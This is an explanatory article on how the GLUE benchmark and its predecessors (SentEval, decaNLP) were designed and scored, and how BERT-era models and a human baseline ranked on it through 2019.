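# GLUE, SuperGLUE and CLUE: how shared test suites for language understanding shaped the comparison of models

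## Comparing language models before 2018

GLUE, SuperGLUE and CLUE are benchmark suites for natural language understanding (NLU), which covers tasks where a system must judge or answer something about a text. A benchmark suite is a fixed set of tasks, each with its own data and metric, on which a system gets one overall score. GLUE (2018) and SuperGLUE (2019) are in English, and CLUE (2020) is in Chinese. Each has eight or nine tasks and a leaderboard, a public ranking of submitted systems by aggregate score, which is the unweighted mean of their task scores.

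Most of the data sets and metrics in these suites are older than the suites themselves. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) based all nine of its data sets on existing ones that the field already regarded as challenging, and mostly kept their metrics. The scores quoted below date from 2016 to 2018, and later models have long since surpassed them.

### The tasks

In sentiment analysis, a system labels a text as positive or negative. *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) includes this negative film review among its examples from data sets of the time: "Too slow for a younger crowd, too shallow for an older one."

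In paraphrase detection, a system decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), a collection of sentence pairs from online news, includes the pair "The procedure is generally performed in the second or third trimester" and "The technique is used during the second and, occasionally, third trimester of pregnancy". The annotators labeled this pair a paraphrase, although "occasionally" changes the meaning a little. In a graded version of the task, people rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, and the system must predict the rating.

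Natural language inference (NLI) means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "A small girl wearing a pink jacket is riding on a carousel" entails "The carousel is moving", contradicts "The girl is asleep in bed" and is neutral with respect to "The girl's mother is watching".

Pronoun reference is the task of finding whom or what a pronoun stands for. The hard cases are Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that readers must resolve using everyday knowledge. McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) give this example in *The Natural Language Decathlon*: "Joan made sure to thank Susan for the help she had given." "She" refers to Susan, but changing "given" to "received" makes it refer to Joan, with the grammar unchanged.

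In reading comprehension, the system answers a question about a given passage. The best-known data set of the period, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), holds 107,785 questions that paid online workers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a passage on weather with the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", whose answer is "gravity".

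### Word vectors, pre-training and fine-tuning

Neural networks compute with numbers, so they represent each word as a word vector, a list of often 300 numbers. A program learns these vectors from large amounts of text, so that words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. By 2018 most of the best systems started from ready-made word vectors. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, pointed out that these vectors fill only the network's first layer, while the layers above start from random values and have to learn from the labelled examples of a single task. A fixed vector also gives "bank" the same numbers whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) addressed this second problem with ELMo, which computes a word's vector from the sentence around it. ELMo cut the errors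 of existing systems by up to 20% in relative terms.

Pre-training goes further and prepares the whole network. The model learns from unlabelled text by predicting a hidden word or the next word, so the text itself supplies the right answers. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on labelled examples of one task. Howard and Ruder pre-trained a model on 103 million words of Wikipedia and fine-tuned it on film reviews. With 100 labelled reviews, it matched a model trained from scratch on 1,000. When they also trained it on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched a model trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled ones.

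ELMo falls between the two stages because it keeps the pre-trained part fixed and feeds its output into a separate network built for the task. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, call this the feature-based approach and contrast it with fine-tuning, which adjusts all the pre-trained parameters and adds very few new ones. For an NLI task with three labels, their larger model adds only a 3 × 1,024 matrix of weights to about 340 million pre-trained ones. Because so few weights are new, fine-tuning can work with a few thousand labelled examples, and one pre-trained model can be adapted to many tasks with little extra training.

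### Training, development and test data

Researchers normally divide a data set into three parts. They train a model on the training set, choose between versions of it on the development set, and publish its score on the test set. SQuAD splits its 536 articles 80/10/10, so the development questions concern articles that are not in the training set. A simple model in the SQuAD paper scored 91.7 on the training questions, much of it through memorization, and 51.0 on the development questions.

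The development set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, though more slowly. Devlin and colleagues tried four learning rates (the size of each training step) for every task and kept whichever did best on the development set. With the larger model, they also restarted training several times on small data sets and kept the best run. The chosen version's lead is partly due to luck on those examples, so its development score is somewhat too high, and a fair estimate requires data that played no part in the choice.

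Private test labels are correct answers that only the organisers hold, so only their server can score a system. *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang, 2017) describes how SQuAD teams submitted runnable code, which the server ran on questions the teams never saw. GLUE has a lighter arrangement, in which researchers download the test sentences without answers, run their system on their own computers and upload its predictions. The missing answers have confused some newcomers. In a thread titled *Incorrect test set labels for RTE and CoLA datasets via load_dataset*, a user of the Hugging Face data library complained that every test label in two GLUE tasks was −1. The reply was that −1 is a placeholder, since the real labels are not public.

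Even when the test answers are hidden, every score a team receives reveals a little about them. A team that uploads twenty variants and reports the best has turned the test set into a second development set. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) treat this as the central problem of running a leaderboard. They call the usual defences, limiting how often a team may submit and rounding the scores, poorly understood heuristics.

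### The metrics

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. For a yes-or-no task it helps to count four cases: true positives (TP, "yes" and right), false positives (FP, "yes" and wrong), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). Then

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the system's "yes" answers that are right
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the real positives that the system finds
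- F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall
- Matthews correlation = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)), which runs from −1 to 1

Papers usually multiply all of these by 100.

The choice matters most when one answer is more common than the other. In MRPC 68% of the pairs are paraphrases. Take 100 such pairs and a "system" that answers "yes" every time: TP is 68, FP is 32, and TN and FN are 0. Accuracy is 68. F1 is 136/168, or about 81. The Matthews formula gives 0 divided by 0, and Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, show that the sensible value to assign is 0. Two other empty strategies make the pattern plainer:

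| Strategy on 68% positives | Accuracy | F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 68 | 81 | 0 |
| Always "no" | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin (expected value) | 50 | 58 | 0 |

F1 ignores true negatives, so it rewards a bias towards "yes" and its value changes if someone swaps the two class labels. Matthews correlation has neither problem. An F1 of 81 on MRPC is therefore only a baseline score. Wang and colleagues tested a model that ignores word order by averaging the word vectors of a sentence. It reached an F1 of 81.5 on MRPC. The same model scored 0 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical, for which GLUE uses Matthews correlation.

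In reading comprehension, the answer is a phrase, and it is usually scored with two metrics. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one that a human annotator gave, ignoring punctuation and articles. The F1 score measures the overlap in words. If the annotators marked "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough", the exact match score is 0, but the precision is 1 and the recall is 2/4 (not counting "the"), which gives an F1 of 67. People also disagree about where an answer begins and ends, which is mostly why human annotators scored only 77.0 on exact match on the SQuAD test set, compared with 86.8 on F1.

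Graded similarity needs a correlation. Pearson correlation takes the system's scores and the human ratings, measures how far each lies from its own average, and checks whether the two sets of deviations rise and fall together:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1. It measures only the straight-line relation between a system's scores and the human ratings, so a system whose every score is exactly half the human rating still gets a perfect 1. Matthews correlation is Pearson correlation computed on yes/no labels written as 1 and 0.

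### SentEval

In 2017 the obvious next step after word vectors was a vector for a whole sentence that would serve any task. Methods for producing such vectors were hard to compare. According to Conneau and Kiela, each group prepared the text differently and used its own classifier and settings, and these details could change the results because many of the data sets were small. They built a toolkit called SentEval to address this problem. *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (Conneau, Kiela and colleagues, 2017) first used it to test their own sentence encoder, InferSent.

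To use SentEval, a researcher supplied one function that took sentences and returned a vector for each. SentEval downloaded the data, trained a simple classifier on the vectors without updating the encoder, and reported the scores. For a sentence pair, the encoder processed each sentence separately, giving vectors u and v, and the classifier received u, v, their absolute difference and their element-by-element product. The tasks included sentiment, question type, paraphrase, natural language inference and similarity. The classifier's settings were the same for everyone, apart from a few that the toolkit tuned on validation data.

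This made encoders comparable. On film reviews, averaged word vectors scored 77.4, InferSent 81.1, and the best system trained directly on the task 83.1. Scores on paraphrase differed little, with all six baselines getting an F1 between 80.9 and 83.1, about the same as always answering "yes". The 2017 paper also combined the results of the accuracy tasks in two ways, as a plain average and as an average weighted by the size of each development set. One encoder led another by 0.2 points on the weighted average but tied with it on the plain one.

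Wang and colleagues had two objections to SentEval. The first was that many of its tasks were closely related to sentiment analysis and others were nearly solved. In SentEval's own table, the best system already scored 96.1 on classifying question types. The second, more serious objection was that SentEval required systems to compress each sentence into a frozen vector before comparing a pair. This prevented them from aligning the words of the two sentences, as the best systems for NLI, translation and question answering did. BERT confirmed the problem within months. It takes both sentences as a single input, and Devlin and colleagues note that its summary vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning, so SentEval was poorly suited to evaluating it.

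### decaNLP

McCann and colleagues at Salesforce Research wanted a single model that could perform many language tasks. Their Natural Language Decathlon (decaNLP) of June 2018 covers ten, including translation, summarisation, NLI, sentiment, pronoun reference and the conversion of English questions into database queries. Every example consists of a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the question is "What is the translation from English to German?" and the context is the English sentence. For NLI, the context is the premise, and the question states the hypothesis and lists the three possible labels. Because the question describes the task, the model does not need a separate component for each task.

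Each task has a metric from 0 to 100, and the decaScore is their sum, from 0 to 1,000. McCann and colleagues argue that adding the metrics avoids the problem of weighing them against each other, but it does so only by giving them all equal weight. A correct answer is therefore worth one point of decaScore on the pronoun test, which has 100 questions, and 0.005 points on the NLI test, which has 20,000 pairs.

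The paper's best model scored 571.7 on the validation data. It trained on SQuAD first and then on all ten tasks, which worked better than mixing all the tasks from the start (562.7). The scores of ten copies of the same network, each trained on a single task, add up to 586.1, but the paper omits this total because separate models do not form one system unless something chooses between them. Joint training helped on some tasks and hurt on others. In the evenly mixed version, the score for extracting kinds of facts absent from training rose from 15.6 to 28.0, while the translation score fell from 25.5 to 16.1.

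The first version of the GLUE paper appeared two months before decaNLP, so its comparison of the two came in a revision. The revision says that decaNLP lacks GLUE's leaderboard and tools for error analysis, although McCann and colleagues had announced a leaderboard for decaNLP. Its stronger criticism is that decaNLP's goal was "more ambitious but less immediately practical". To enter decaNLP, a researcher with a good NLI system would first have to rebuild it as a general question answerer that could also translate and summarise. GLUE would accept any system that could label a sentence or a pair of sentences, even one that used a separate model for each task.

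## The design of GLUE, 2018

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) came out in April 2018. Samuel Bowman, a computational linguist at New York University, created it with colleagues there, at the University of Washington and at Google's AI company DeepMind. In Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*, Bowman calls its tasks "a fairly representative sample of what the research community thought were interesting challenges" and says they were meant to be easy for people. Besides the nine tasks and the leaderboard, GLUE has a diagnostic set, a small hand-made collection of sentence pairs that does not count towards the ranking.

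### The nine tasks

The sizes below are the rounded figures that Wang and colleagues give. Each example is a sentence or a pair of sentences.

| Task | What the system decides | Source of the text | Training | Test | Metric | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) | Is the sentence grammatical? | Books and articles on linguistics | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation | Uneven |
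| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2) | Positive or negative? | Film reviews | 67,000 | 1,800 | Accuracy | Even |
| Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC) | Same meaning? | Online news | 3,700 | 1,700 | Accuracy and F1 | 68% "yes" |
| Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark (STS-B) | How similar, on a graded scale? | Headlines, captions, NLI data | 7,000 | 1,400 | Pearson and Spearman correlation | No classes |
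| Quora Question Pairs (QQP) | Same question? | The question site Quora | 364,000 | 391,000 | Accuracy and F1 | 37% "yes" |
| Multi-Genre NLI (MNLI) | Entailment, contradiction or neither? | Ten genres, such as fiction and transcribed speech | 393,000 | 20,000 | Accuracy on two test sections | Even, three classes |
| Question-answering NLI (QNLI) | Does the sentence contain the answer? | SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 108,000 | 5,700 | Accuracy | Even |
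| Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) | Entailment or not? | News and Wikipedia | 2,500 | 3,000 | Accuracy | Even |
| Winograd NLI (WNLI) | Entailment or not? | Winograd schemas; fiction books for the test | 634 | 146 | Accuracy | Even in training, 35% "yes" in the test |

Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks, so a system does well if it puts the sentence pairs in the right order, even if the distances between its scores are wrong.

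MNLI has a "matched" test section, with the same kinds of text as the training data, and a "mismatched" one with other kinds. A large gap between the two accuracies would suggest that a model had learned features of the training genres more than how to draw inferences.

RTE merges data from four competitions in an annual series. Some of these datasets had three labels, so Wang and colleagues combined "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailment".

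### Reasons for the design

Existing data sets gave Wang and colleagues the range of genres, sizes and levels of difficulty they wanted, but the test labels for five of GLUE's nine tasks had already been public in some form. GLUE therefore relied on entrants not to look up the answers for five ninths of the aggregate score. For the other four tasks, the creators of CoLA, QQP and MNLI supplied test labels they had never published, and the creators of the Winograd Schema Challenge privately shared new examples for WNLI. Repeated scoring can also leak the answers, though more slowly, so the website accepts only two submissions per user per day.

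Wang and colleagues warn that the older datasets reused in GLUE contain stereotypes in their texts and annotations, and they do not endorse using the training sets outside research.

GLUE's training sets range from 634 to 393,000 examples. Wang and colleagues deliberately included small ones, on which a model can do well only by using knowledge learned elsewhere. GLUE allows a separate model for each task, but they expected the tasks with little data to make that approach uncompetitive eventually. They hoped researchers would build models that share most of their parameters across tasks.

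Later results support part of this reasoning. In *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, Liu, He and colleagues (2019) trained BERT jointly on all the GLUE tasks. Accuracy on RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, rose from 70.1 to 81.4, while accuracy on MNLI hardly changed. But outside knowledge could also come from pretraining. BERT had already beaten every earlier entry with a separately fine-tuned copy for each task, because all the copies started from the same pretraining on unlabelled text.

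GLUE does not restrict model architecture, so it does not require the frozen sentence vectors used in SentEval. Its rules on training data are equally loose, and Wang and colleagues recommend the 550,000 labelled pairs of the Stanford NLI corpus as additional training material for MNLI. This let very different methods onto one leaderboard, but it also means that two entries can differ in method, size and training data at once. The website gives a short description and a parameter count for each entry. The ranking does not show which of the differences produced a higher score.

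### Turning SQuAD into QNLI

In SQuAD, a system answers a question by selecting a phrase from a passage, which does not fit GLUE's format of labelling sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore split each passage into sentences and paired each one with the question. The system has to decide whether the sentence contains the answer. For "What causes precipitation to fall?", the sentence that mentions gravity is labelled "yes", and a sentence that only lists forms of precipitation is labelled "no".

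Most such pairs would be easy, because the sentence with the answer usually shares the most words with the question. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues first dropped the pairs with little overlap. They then kept all the cases where the sentence most similar to the question, measured by comparing averaged word vectors, did not contain the answer. They added an equal number of cases where the most similar sentence did contain the answer but another came a close second. A system that only counts shared words should do badly on this selection. The conversion also removes SQuAD's guarantee that the text the system sees contains the answer.

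The first release of QNLI still guaranteed that one of the sentences paired with each question contained the answer. Liu and colleagues grouped the sentences for each question and trained their model to score the one with the answer above the rest, instead of making a separate yes-or-no decision about each. Choosing the best of a few candidates is easier than judging each alone when one of them must be right. On the development set, BERT scored 90.5 with separate decisions, and the same pre-trained model scored 96.1 with ranking. Liu and colleagues took the gap as proof that the formulation of a problem matters. It also shows that the data contained a clue unrelated to understanding any single pair.

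The first release of QNLI expired on 30 January 2019 and was replaced by a second, which has 104,743 training pairs and 5,463 each for development and testing, according to PyTorch's *Source code for torchtext.datasets.qnli*. The jointly trained model of Liu and colleagues led BERT by 6.9 points on the first release (97.4 to 90.5) and by 0.5 on the second (92.9 to 92.4).

The replacement also meant that older and newer scores were not fully comparable. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, report that the larger BERT model gained 1.6 points from the new test set alone. That adds about 0.2 to the aggregate score, a small difference but sometimes at least as large as the gap between neighbours on a leaderboard.

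People still use this method. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) applies it to Turkish Wikipedia, except that a language model writes the questions and human annotators review a sample. This produces about 140,000 combinations of question, answer and passage, which the paper then splits into sentence pairs as in QNLI.

### Turning Winograd schemas into WNLI

WNLI replaces the pronoun in a Winograd schema with each candidate in turn, and the model must decide whether the resulting sentence follows from the original. For example, "Joan made sure to thank Susan for the help she had given" is paired with "Susan had given help", which follows, and with "Joan had given help", which does not.

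In the original challenge, a system chooses one candidate for each pronoun. In WNLI it judges each pair separately and may accept both candidates or neither. Wang and colleagues concede that a WNLI score therefore has no systematic relation to a score on the unconverted schemas. A Stanford course handout (2020) adds that WNLI is not adversarial in the sense meant by Hector Levesque, one of the people who proposed the challenge. Levesque had in mind a careful set of questions followed by a study of which kinds of program could answer them, whereas WNLI is an ordinary test made of similar-looking examples.

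Another fault is that some second sentences in the development set also appear in the training set with the opposite label. This happens because changing one word in a schema flips the answer. In an invented example, "Ann was thrilled when her rival Beth announced that she had won" supports the conclusion "Ann had won". Replacing "thrilled" with "crushed" makes the same conclusion false. If one version is in the training set and the other in the development set, a model that has memorised the training answers will get the development question wrong.

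The effect is visible in the scores of the models that Wang and colleagues trained. Those trained on WNLI alone scored between 54.9 and 60.6 percent on the 71 development examples, slightly better than guessing. Those trained on all nine tasks together scored between 9.9 and 32.4 percent. A score of 9.9 percent means 7 right answers out of 71, far worse than guessing. A researcher who uses these examples to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick the one that has learned least from the training data.

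The test set has no such overlap, because its examples are new and come from fiction books. The right answer is "not entailment" for 95 of the 146 examples, so a system that always gives that answer scores 65.1. No launch model did better, and nine of the seventeen scored exactly 65.1. When Nangia and Bowman checked the leaderboard in May 2019, still no system had scored higher, although the people they hired scored 95.9. Some researchers had concluded by then that the task was broken, and Devlin and colleagues left it out of their BERT evaluation. Nangia and Bowman read the human score as evidence that the test is sound and that neural networks were weak where there was little training data and no simple cue to exploit.

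### The aggregate score

The website computes the score in two steps. If a task has two metrics, it first takes their plain average. It then averages the nine task scores:

GLUE score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉) / 9

The strongest model at GLUE's launch was a network that Wang and colleagues trained on all nine tasks at once, using word vectors from ELMo.

| Task | Metrics | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 18.9 | 18.9 |
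| SST-2 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| MRPC | 77.3 and 83.5 | 80.4 |
| QQP | 85.3 and 63.3 | 74.3 |
| STS-B | 72.8 and 71.1 | 71.95 |
| MNLI | 75.6 and 75.9 | 75.75 |
| QNLI | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| RTE | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| Sum | | 620.9 |

Dividing 620.9 by 9 gives 69.0. Nangia and Bowman report a launch score of 70.0, which is the best baseline's score in the revised 2019 paper.

A system that has learned nothing can still average about 41 on GLUE. If it answers "yes" to every paraphrase question and "not entailment" to every WNLI question, and gives one fixed answer on each of the other tasks, it gets 0 on CoLA and STS-B, 33 on MNLI, 50 each on SST-2, QNLI and RTE, 65 on WNLI, and roughly 75 on MRPC and 45 on QQP. The launch model's 69 is therefore some 28 points above this baseline.

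The formula also gives the 146 pairs of WNLI the same weight as the 391,000 question pairs of QQP. One more right answer on WNLI raises the aggregate score by 0.08.

### The launch baselines

Wang and colleagues tested how well the methods of early 2018 performed on GLUE. Their basic model was a BiLSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions and condenses it into one vector. For a pair of sentences, it made two vectors and combined them as in SentEval. They then varied three things.

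The first variation was attention, which lets the network compare the two sentences before condensing them. The network scores the similarity between each word vector uᵢ in one sentence and each word vector vⱼ in the other as uᵢ · vⱼ. It turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the other sentence's word vectors. A second BiLSTM then reads each word's vector together with its average, so the network can match "carousel" in one sentence with "carousel" in the other.

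The word vectors also varied. The basic model used GloVe, a standard set of fixed vectors. ELMo replaced them with vectors computed in context, and CoVe added vectors from a network trained to translate English into German.

Finally, they trained every version in two ways. In single-task training, each task got its own network. In multi-task training, all nine tasks shared one BiLSTM and kept separate classifiers, and at each step the program picked a task with a probability proportional to its number of training examples. These are the resulting aggregate scores:

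| Model | Single-task | Multi-task |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| with ELMo | 66.2 | 64.8 |
| with CoVe | 62.4 | 62.2 |
| with attention | 60.0 | 65.7 |
| with attention and ELMo | 64.8 | 69.0 |
| with attention and CoVe | 60.8 | 64.3 |

Multi-task training mainly helped the models with attention, which gained between 3.5 and 5.7 points. These models have more parameters to fit, and attention lowered scores when models were trained on each task separately. The effect also varied by task. For the model with attention and ELMo, joint training raised RTE from 50.4 to 61.2 and QNLI from 61.1 to 81.7, but cut CoLA from 35.0 to 18.9. No other GLUE task resembles judging grammar, so training on the others offered little help with CoLA.

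Wang and colleagues used the same settings for every task to make the comparison fair, so the single-task scores are not the best that specialized models could achieve in 2018. The table shows how sharing affects one fixed network, but it doesn't establish that a shared network beats a well-tuned single-task one.

On the development set, however, the 2019 version of the paper reports higher scores for single-task than for joint training in all six models. Much of this difference is due to WNLI. The model with attention and ELMo averages 67.9 when trained task by task and 67.3 when trained jointly, but without WNLI the joint version leads by 72.9 to 69.4. Wang and colleagues also used the development average to decide when to stop joint training and which of three runs to submit, so WNLI's 71 faulty examples counted for one-ninth of the score used in both decisions.

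Adding ELMo raised the single-task BiLSTM's overall score by 4.2 points. About half of that gain came from CoLA, where the score rose from 15.7 to 35.0. The sentiment analysis score rose from 85.9 to 90.2, while the RTE and STS-B scores fell slightly. Knowledge learned from unlabelled text, in this form, thus helped most on tasks that judge single sentences and did little for tasks that compare two.

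The paper also tested five ready-made sentence encoders of the type SentEval was built to evaluate. The best, GenSen, scored 66.6 overall, ahead of every BiLSTM except the jointly trained one with attention and ELMo, but only 7.7 on CoLA. Wang and colleagues concluded that solving GLUE was beyond the methods available at the time. BERT scored 80.5 six months after GLUE's launch.

### The diagnostic set

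GLUE includes a second, much smaller test of 550 sentence pairs, because researchers cannot see from an average score of 69 what a model gets wrong. Wang and colleagues took 100 pairs each from news articles, the discussion site Reddit, Wikipedia and papers on computational linguistics, and made up the other 150. They usually made a pair by changing a small part of one sentence, so that the two versions share most of their words and a system cannot tell the label from the overlap. Each pair counts twice, once in each direction, because entailment often runs only one way. This gives 1,100 examples, of which 42% are entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction.

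Each example has tags for the linguistic phenomena it involves, which fall into four groups. An example can belong to several groups, so the group counts add up to more than 1,100.

| Group | Examples | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical semantics (the meaning of words) | 368 | "I barely finished" entails "I finished"; "I almost finished" contradicts it |
| Predicate-argument structure (who does what to whom) | 424 | "Jake broke the vase" entails "the vase broke" but not "Jake broke" |
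| Logic | 364 | "I have no pet squirrels" entails "I have no happy pet squirrels" but not "I have no pets" |
| Knowledge and common sense | 284 | Someone who offers up a Tesla roadster offers up a car |

Teams do not train on the diagnostic set. They use it to test the classifier they trained on MNLI, and the website reports the results by group and by phenomenon.

Since the three labels are not equally common, the metric is R3, an extension of Matthews correlation to three classes:

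R3 = (c·n − Σ pₖtₖ) / √((n² − Σ pₖ²)(n² − Σ tₖ²))

Here n is the number of examples and c is the number the system answered correctly. For each label k, pₖ is how often the system chose k and tₖ is how often k was the correct label. A perfect system scores 1, and one that always gives the same answer scores 0.

To measure human performance, six language-processing researchers each labelled 100 of the examples. Their average R3 was 0.80, compared with 0.28 for the best model at launch. They agreed well, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Because the annotators were experts, 0.80 does not measure how an ordinary reader would score.

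The best model on the diagnostic set used attention and ELMo and was trained on single tasks. The multi-task version of this model scored highest on the nine tasks but got 0.23 on the diagnostic set, so even among these baselines a higher GLUE score did not guarantee a better grasp of inference. In general the jointly trained models did worse on the diagnostic set, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the other tasks interfered with what the network learned from MNLI.

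The results for single phenomena are more informative than the totals. Most models could handle universal statements, such as concluding from "All parakeets have two wings" that "My parakeet has two wings". The best scored 0.85, though the word "all" may have been enough of a hint. The basic single-task BiLSTM scored only 0.04 on double negation but 0.42 with ELMo, perhaps because "not bad" and "okay" appear in similar contexts in ordinary text.

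The squirrel example in the table above shows a third pattern. Having a pet squirrel implies having a pet, but negation reverses the direction of entailment, so having no pets implies having no pet squirrels. Models with attention detected that one word was more general than the other but often predicted entailment in the wrong direction, and two of the jointly trained ones scored −0.20. No model scored above 0 on restrictive modifiers, where the system must distinguish finishing "all of my homework due today" from finishing all of my homework.

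Wang and colleagues advise against reading too much into these numbers. They picked the examples by hand to expose particular phenomena, so the set does not represent language as people use it. They recommend comparing models on the same phenomenon rather than comparing one model's scores across phenomena, because the categories differ in difficulty and mix of labels.

Wang and colleagues also checked the diagnostic set for shortcuts, surface patterns that give away the label. Paid workers who write sentences for NLI data often leave such patterns. For example, a sentence written to contradict another may contain "not" unusually often. To test for shortcuts, Wang and colleagues trained two simple word-based classifiers on only the second sentences of the Stanford NLI corpus and of MNLI, hiding the premises, and then ran them on the diagnostic set. The classifiers were right 32.7% and 36.4%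 of the time, about what random guessing among three labels would give, so clues learned from those two training sets do not carry over to the diagnostic examples. The check covered only the diagnostic set, and MNLI, whose 393,000 training pairs came from paid workers, did turn out to contain shortcuts.

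## BERT, its successors and the GLUE ranking, 2018 to 2019

The best GLUE score rose from 70.0 at launch to 88.5 in July 2019. This passed the human baseline of 87.1, the score of human annotators on a sample of the test items. A rise in the average can hide large differences between tasks, so the table gives the main entries' scores on four of the nine tasks as well as their aggregate scores.

| System | Date | Aggregate | CoLA | RTE | WNLI | MNLI (matched) |
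|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo with attention, one network per task | 2018 | 66.5 | 35.0 | 50.4 | 65.1 | 76.9 |
| ELMo with attention, one shared network | 2018 | 70.0 | 33.6 | 58.9 | 65.1 | 74.1 |
| GPT | 2018 | 72.8 | 45.4 | 56.0 | 53.4 | 82.1 |
| BERT | October 2018 | 80.5 | 60.5 | 70.1 | 65.1 | 86.7 |
| MT-DNN | February 2019 | 82.7 | 62.5 | 81.4 | 65.1 | 86.7 |
| MT-DNN, distilled | April 2019 | 83.7 | 65.4 | 85.1 | 65.1 | 87.5 |
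| MT-DNN, ensemble | June 2019 | 87.6 | 68.4 | 86.3 | 89.0 | 87.9 |
| XLNet | June 2019 | 88.4 | 67.8 | 86.3 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 88.5 | 67.8 | 88.2 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| Human baseline | May 2019 | 87.1 | 66.4 | 93.6 | 95.9 | 92.0 |

The two ELMo rows come from the revised GLUE paper, whose scores are one to two points higher than those of the 2018 version.

### GPT and BERT

OpenAI's GPT is a Transformer, a network that computes each word's vector by attention to other words. OpenAI pre-trained it to predict the next word and then fine-tuned all of its parameters on each task. Its GLUE score was 6.3 points higher than that of the ELMo model with one network per task. Nearly half of the gain came from the graded similarity task, STS-B, where the score rose from 54.0 to 81.0. On WNLI, GPT scored 53.4, 11.7 points less than a system gets by always answering "not entailment".

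In GPT, a word's vector can depend only on the words to its left, because otherwise the network's input would include the word it has to predict. Devlin and colleagues avoided this restriction by picking 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage, replacing most of them with a blank marker, and training BERT to recover the picked tokens from the context on both sides. BERT is also trained to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text.

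BERT's official GLUE score was 7.7 points above GPT's. The largest gains were on CoLA (15.1), RTE (14.1) and WNLI (11.7), which together account for 4.5 of the 7.7 points. Neither system could do WNLI, which tests pronoun understanding, and BERT's score of 65.1 is exactly what a system gets by giving the same answer every time. The WNLI gain still added 1.3 points to BERT's lead.

Devlin and colleagues' comparison on the other eight tasks helps to separate the effects of size and method. GPT averaged 75.1, the smaller BERT 79.6 and the larger one 82.1. The smaller BERT is the same size as GPT and has almost the same architecture, apart from the direction of attention. About two thirds of the improvement over GPT therefore came without a larger model, and the rest came from increasing the number of parameters from 110 million to 340 million.

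### MT-DNN

Liu and colleagues at Microsoft built MT-DNN by training BERT jointly on all the GLUE tasks. Joint training alone gave a GLUE score of 81.7, and then fine-tuning a copy for each task raised it to 82.7. The RTE task accounted for 1.3 of the 2.2 points by which the fine-tuned version beat BERT.

The same team next used distillation to train a single model from ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions are averaged. An ensemble usually beats any of its members but takes several times as much computation to run. In *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding*, Liu, He and colleagues (2019) trained ensembles of three models on each of four GLUE tasks. They then trained a single model on both the correct labels and the ensembles' probabilities, which include uncertainty that the labels leave out. For example,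 "Tom and I had an interesting conversation" could be positive or negative, and an ensemble can divide its probability between the two labels.

Distillation raised the single MT-DNN model's GLUE score to 83.7, from the 82.2 that the undistilled model had on the leaderboard at the time. The biggest gains were again on RTE (75.5 to 85.1) and CoLA (61.5 to 65.4). CoLA had no teacher ensemble, so its gain must have come through the layers that the tasks share.

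Two other entries were within half a point on 1 April 2019. Snorkel MeTaL, at 83.2, was an ensemble. ALICE, at 83.3, had no published description, so its competitors could not tell whether it was one model or several.

### The human baseline

By May 2019 the top GLUE score was 83.9. It belonged to a system that Nangia and Bowman call BigBird and attribute to the MT-DNN team. Its task scores almost match those of the distilled model. Nobody had yet measured how well people do on the same tests, so it was unclear how much room models had left to improve.

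Nangia and Bowman hired non-expert crowdworkers through an online platform. For each task, workers read short instructions and labelled 20 examples from the development set. Anyone who got less than 65% right could not continue, but this was a weak filter because workers could change their answers after checking them against the solutions.

The qualified workers then labelled 500 randomly chosen test items per task, or 145 for WNLI, whose test set is barely larger. Five people labelled each item, and the organisers took the majority label, or the average rating for STS-B. Pay averaged about 17 dollars an hour for this phase.

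The human score on GLUE was 87.1, 6.6 points above BERT and 3.2 above BigBird. People were ahead on six of the nine tasks. Their largest leads over BERT were on WNLI (30.8 points) and RTE (23.5), the two NLI tasks with the least training data.

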